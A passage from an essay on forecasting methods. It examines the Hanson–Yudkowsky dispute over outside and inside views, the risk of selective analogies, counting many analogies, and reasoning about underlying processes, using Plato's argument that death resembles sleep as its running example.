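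Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never claimed his analysis was the only or best outside view, or that it overruled every inside view. He thinks inside and outside views are usually roughly equal in value. Uncertainty makes it harder to choose a reference class, but it also makes it harder to decide which causes to include in a detailed model and to estimate how likely each outcome is. Hanson adds that errors build up quickly in detailed reasoning. If a forecast depends on five independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is 59 per cent.

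He also says his comparisons don't look superficial to people who know the research on innovation and growth. He proposes that both sides compare the general concepts they use and how reliable those concepts have been. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky responds that anyone who groups AI with farming has already used causal reasoning to decide what the two have in common, and should defend that reasoning openly.

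Hanson's worry about excuses has some experimental support. In the computer assignment study, students who finished later than predicted rated the reasons they gave as more temporary and more specific to that assignment than students who finished on time did. People who explain each failure this way are unlikely to learn from their record.

But some differences are real, and a forecaster can often tell them from excuses by checking whether the past cases had them too. Many managers of late software projects also thought they had unusually good programmers, so that difference deserves little weight. No one who woke from sleep had a decayed body, so decay is a good reason not to treat death as another case of sleep. Excluding a case from a record doesn't show what will happen in that case, so Yudkowsky needs his own evidence about AI just as much as Hanson does.

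Selective comparison is also common in arguments about whether AI will be dangerous. Some people compare AI to a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could maul its keeper as an adult. Critics suspect that these people chose the chimpanzee because it is frightening, and ask why they didn't choose a golden retriever. The critics would prefer detailed arguments about how AI systems work and how people will train and use them. The best reply is that nobody has a detailed theory of systems that don't yet exist, so the critics' own forecasts also depend on comparisons, usually with present systems. Readers can at least examine an openly stated analogy.

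### Counting many analogies

One way to limit selection is to collect many analogies without regard to their conclusions and count how many come out each way, perhaps giving more weight to the closer ones. To apply this to death, one could list things that stop and note whether they start again:

| What stops | Does it start again? |
|---|---|
| Sleep, a faint, general anaesthesia, hibernation | Usually |
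| Daylight, summer | Yes |
| A candle, a soap bubble, a snowman, a smashed clock | No |

Six of the ten cases in this list start again, but that figure depends on what counts as a separate case. Sleep, fainting, anaesthesia and hibernation all involve a living body that can recover. Daylight and summer both return because of the Earth's regular motion. Only two out of six start again if each group counts as one case, but nearly all do if every night's sleep counts separately.

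The list is also not a random sample. There is no complete collection of things that resemble death to sample from, so anyone who wants a higher figure can add the tides and the phases of the moon. The count therefore gives no usable probability of another life, but it does show someone who had thought only of sleep that there are many other comparisons.

A variation uses the best analogy on each side to decide what evidence to seek. People can check whether a dead body keeps whatever allows a sleeper to wake, as the sleep analogy implies, and whether death uses up or destroys something that life needs, as the candle analogy implies. These questions are more useful than the count because people can investigate them without first agreeing on which analogy is closer.

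The candle can also serve as a counterexample, and it doesn't have to resemble life to do so. Plato's argument depends on a general rule that when one opposite comes from another, the change also runs the other way. Being lit and being out are opposites, but a candle that has burned all its wax goes out and can't be relit, so the rule is false. Life might still return after death, but Plato needs a reason that applies to life in particular.

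### Saying which method is meant

People now use "outside view" for many things, including reference classes, loose analogies, trends, expert opinion and a dislike of strange ideas. One proposal is to drop the phrase and name the method instead. Someone who says "I am using an analogy" can't claim support from the planning studies, because those studies tested predictions about repeated tasks.

By this standard, the arguments from sleep and from the candle are both analogies. Plato's research-based defence fails, and so would the same defence of the candle argument. This doesn't make either argument stronger relative to the other, but it shows that neither side ever had this reason for confidence.

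Naming the method also draws attention to dead people, a reference class the dialogue leaves out. Billions of people have died, and nobody has reliably observed one return to life after the body had decayed. This record is very strong evidence that a particular corpse won't revive, and it supports the candle analogy. But Plato was asking about souls in Hades, and the record contains no observations of them.

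Yudkowsky predicted that people would get round the proposal by calling their favourite analogies "reference class forecasts". Supporters of the proposal reply that the new name at least prompts listeners to ask which class the speaker used and why. If asked this about his argument in the *Phaedo*, Plato would have to answer "processes that go in cycles", and a listener could then ask how he knows that life is one of them.

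### Arguing about the process itself

Phaecrinon recommends trying to work out what happens inside the thing in question. Engineers do this when they build a new kind of bridge or land a spacecraft on the moon for the first time. They have no record of identical projects, but they understand the parts well enough to calculate how the whole will behave.

Plato objects that people trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have succeeded before, so this trust itself rests on an outside view. Phaecrinon replies that this concedes his point, since past results then support detailed reasoning in some fields and comparison with past cases in others. He admits that predictions about poorly understood processes will be much less certain than an engineer's. He still prefers them to arguments over which superficial similarity matters, because people who disagree about a process can look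 for evidence that would settle the question.

A sleeper can wake because her heart and lungs keep her brain supplied with oxygen and the brain structures that support awareness remain in place. After death the supply stops and those structures break down. If awareness depends on them, it cannot return by itself. The candle analogy is right on this point, but only because the candle has also lost what it needs to keep burning.

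This approach also works for cases that fit neither analogy. Doctors can sometimes revive a person whose heart stopped a few minutes earlier, because her brain has not yet suffered too much damage. She would not have woken by herself, as a sleeper does, and she has not used up everything she needs, as a burnt-out candle has. Someone who knows the process can explain why she may survive a few minutes without a heartbeat but not a few days.

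The conclusion still depends on the assumption that awareness needs a working brain. Much evidence supports this, including the effects of anaesthetics and brain injuries, but Plato's Socrates would deny it. He could say that anaesthetics and injuries only interrupt the soul's connection with the body. The dispute would then be about whether a soul can exist without a brain, and another analogy with a process that stops would not help to resolve it.

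Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with Plato pointing out that two people who argue about the process may agree on something foolish, and that a crude comparison might have been more reliable than their best theory. Forecasters can check which method is more reliable for essays and theses by comparing each method's predictions with what happens, but they can't do this for the experience of being dead.
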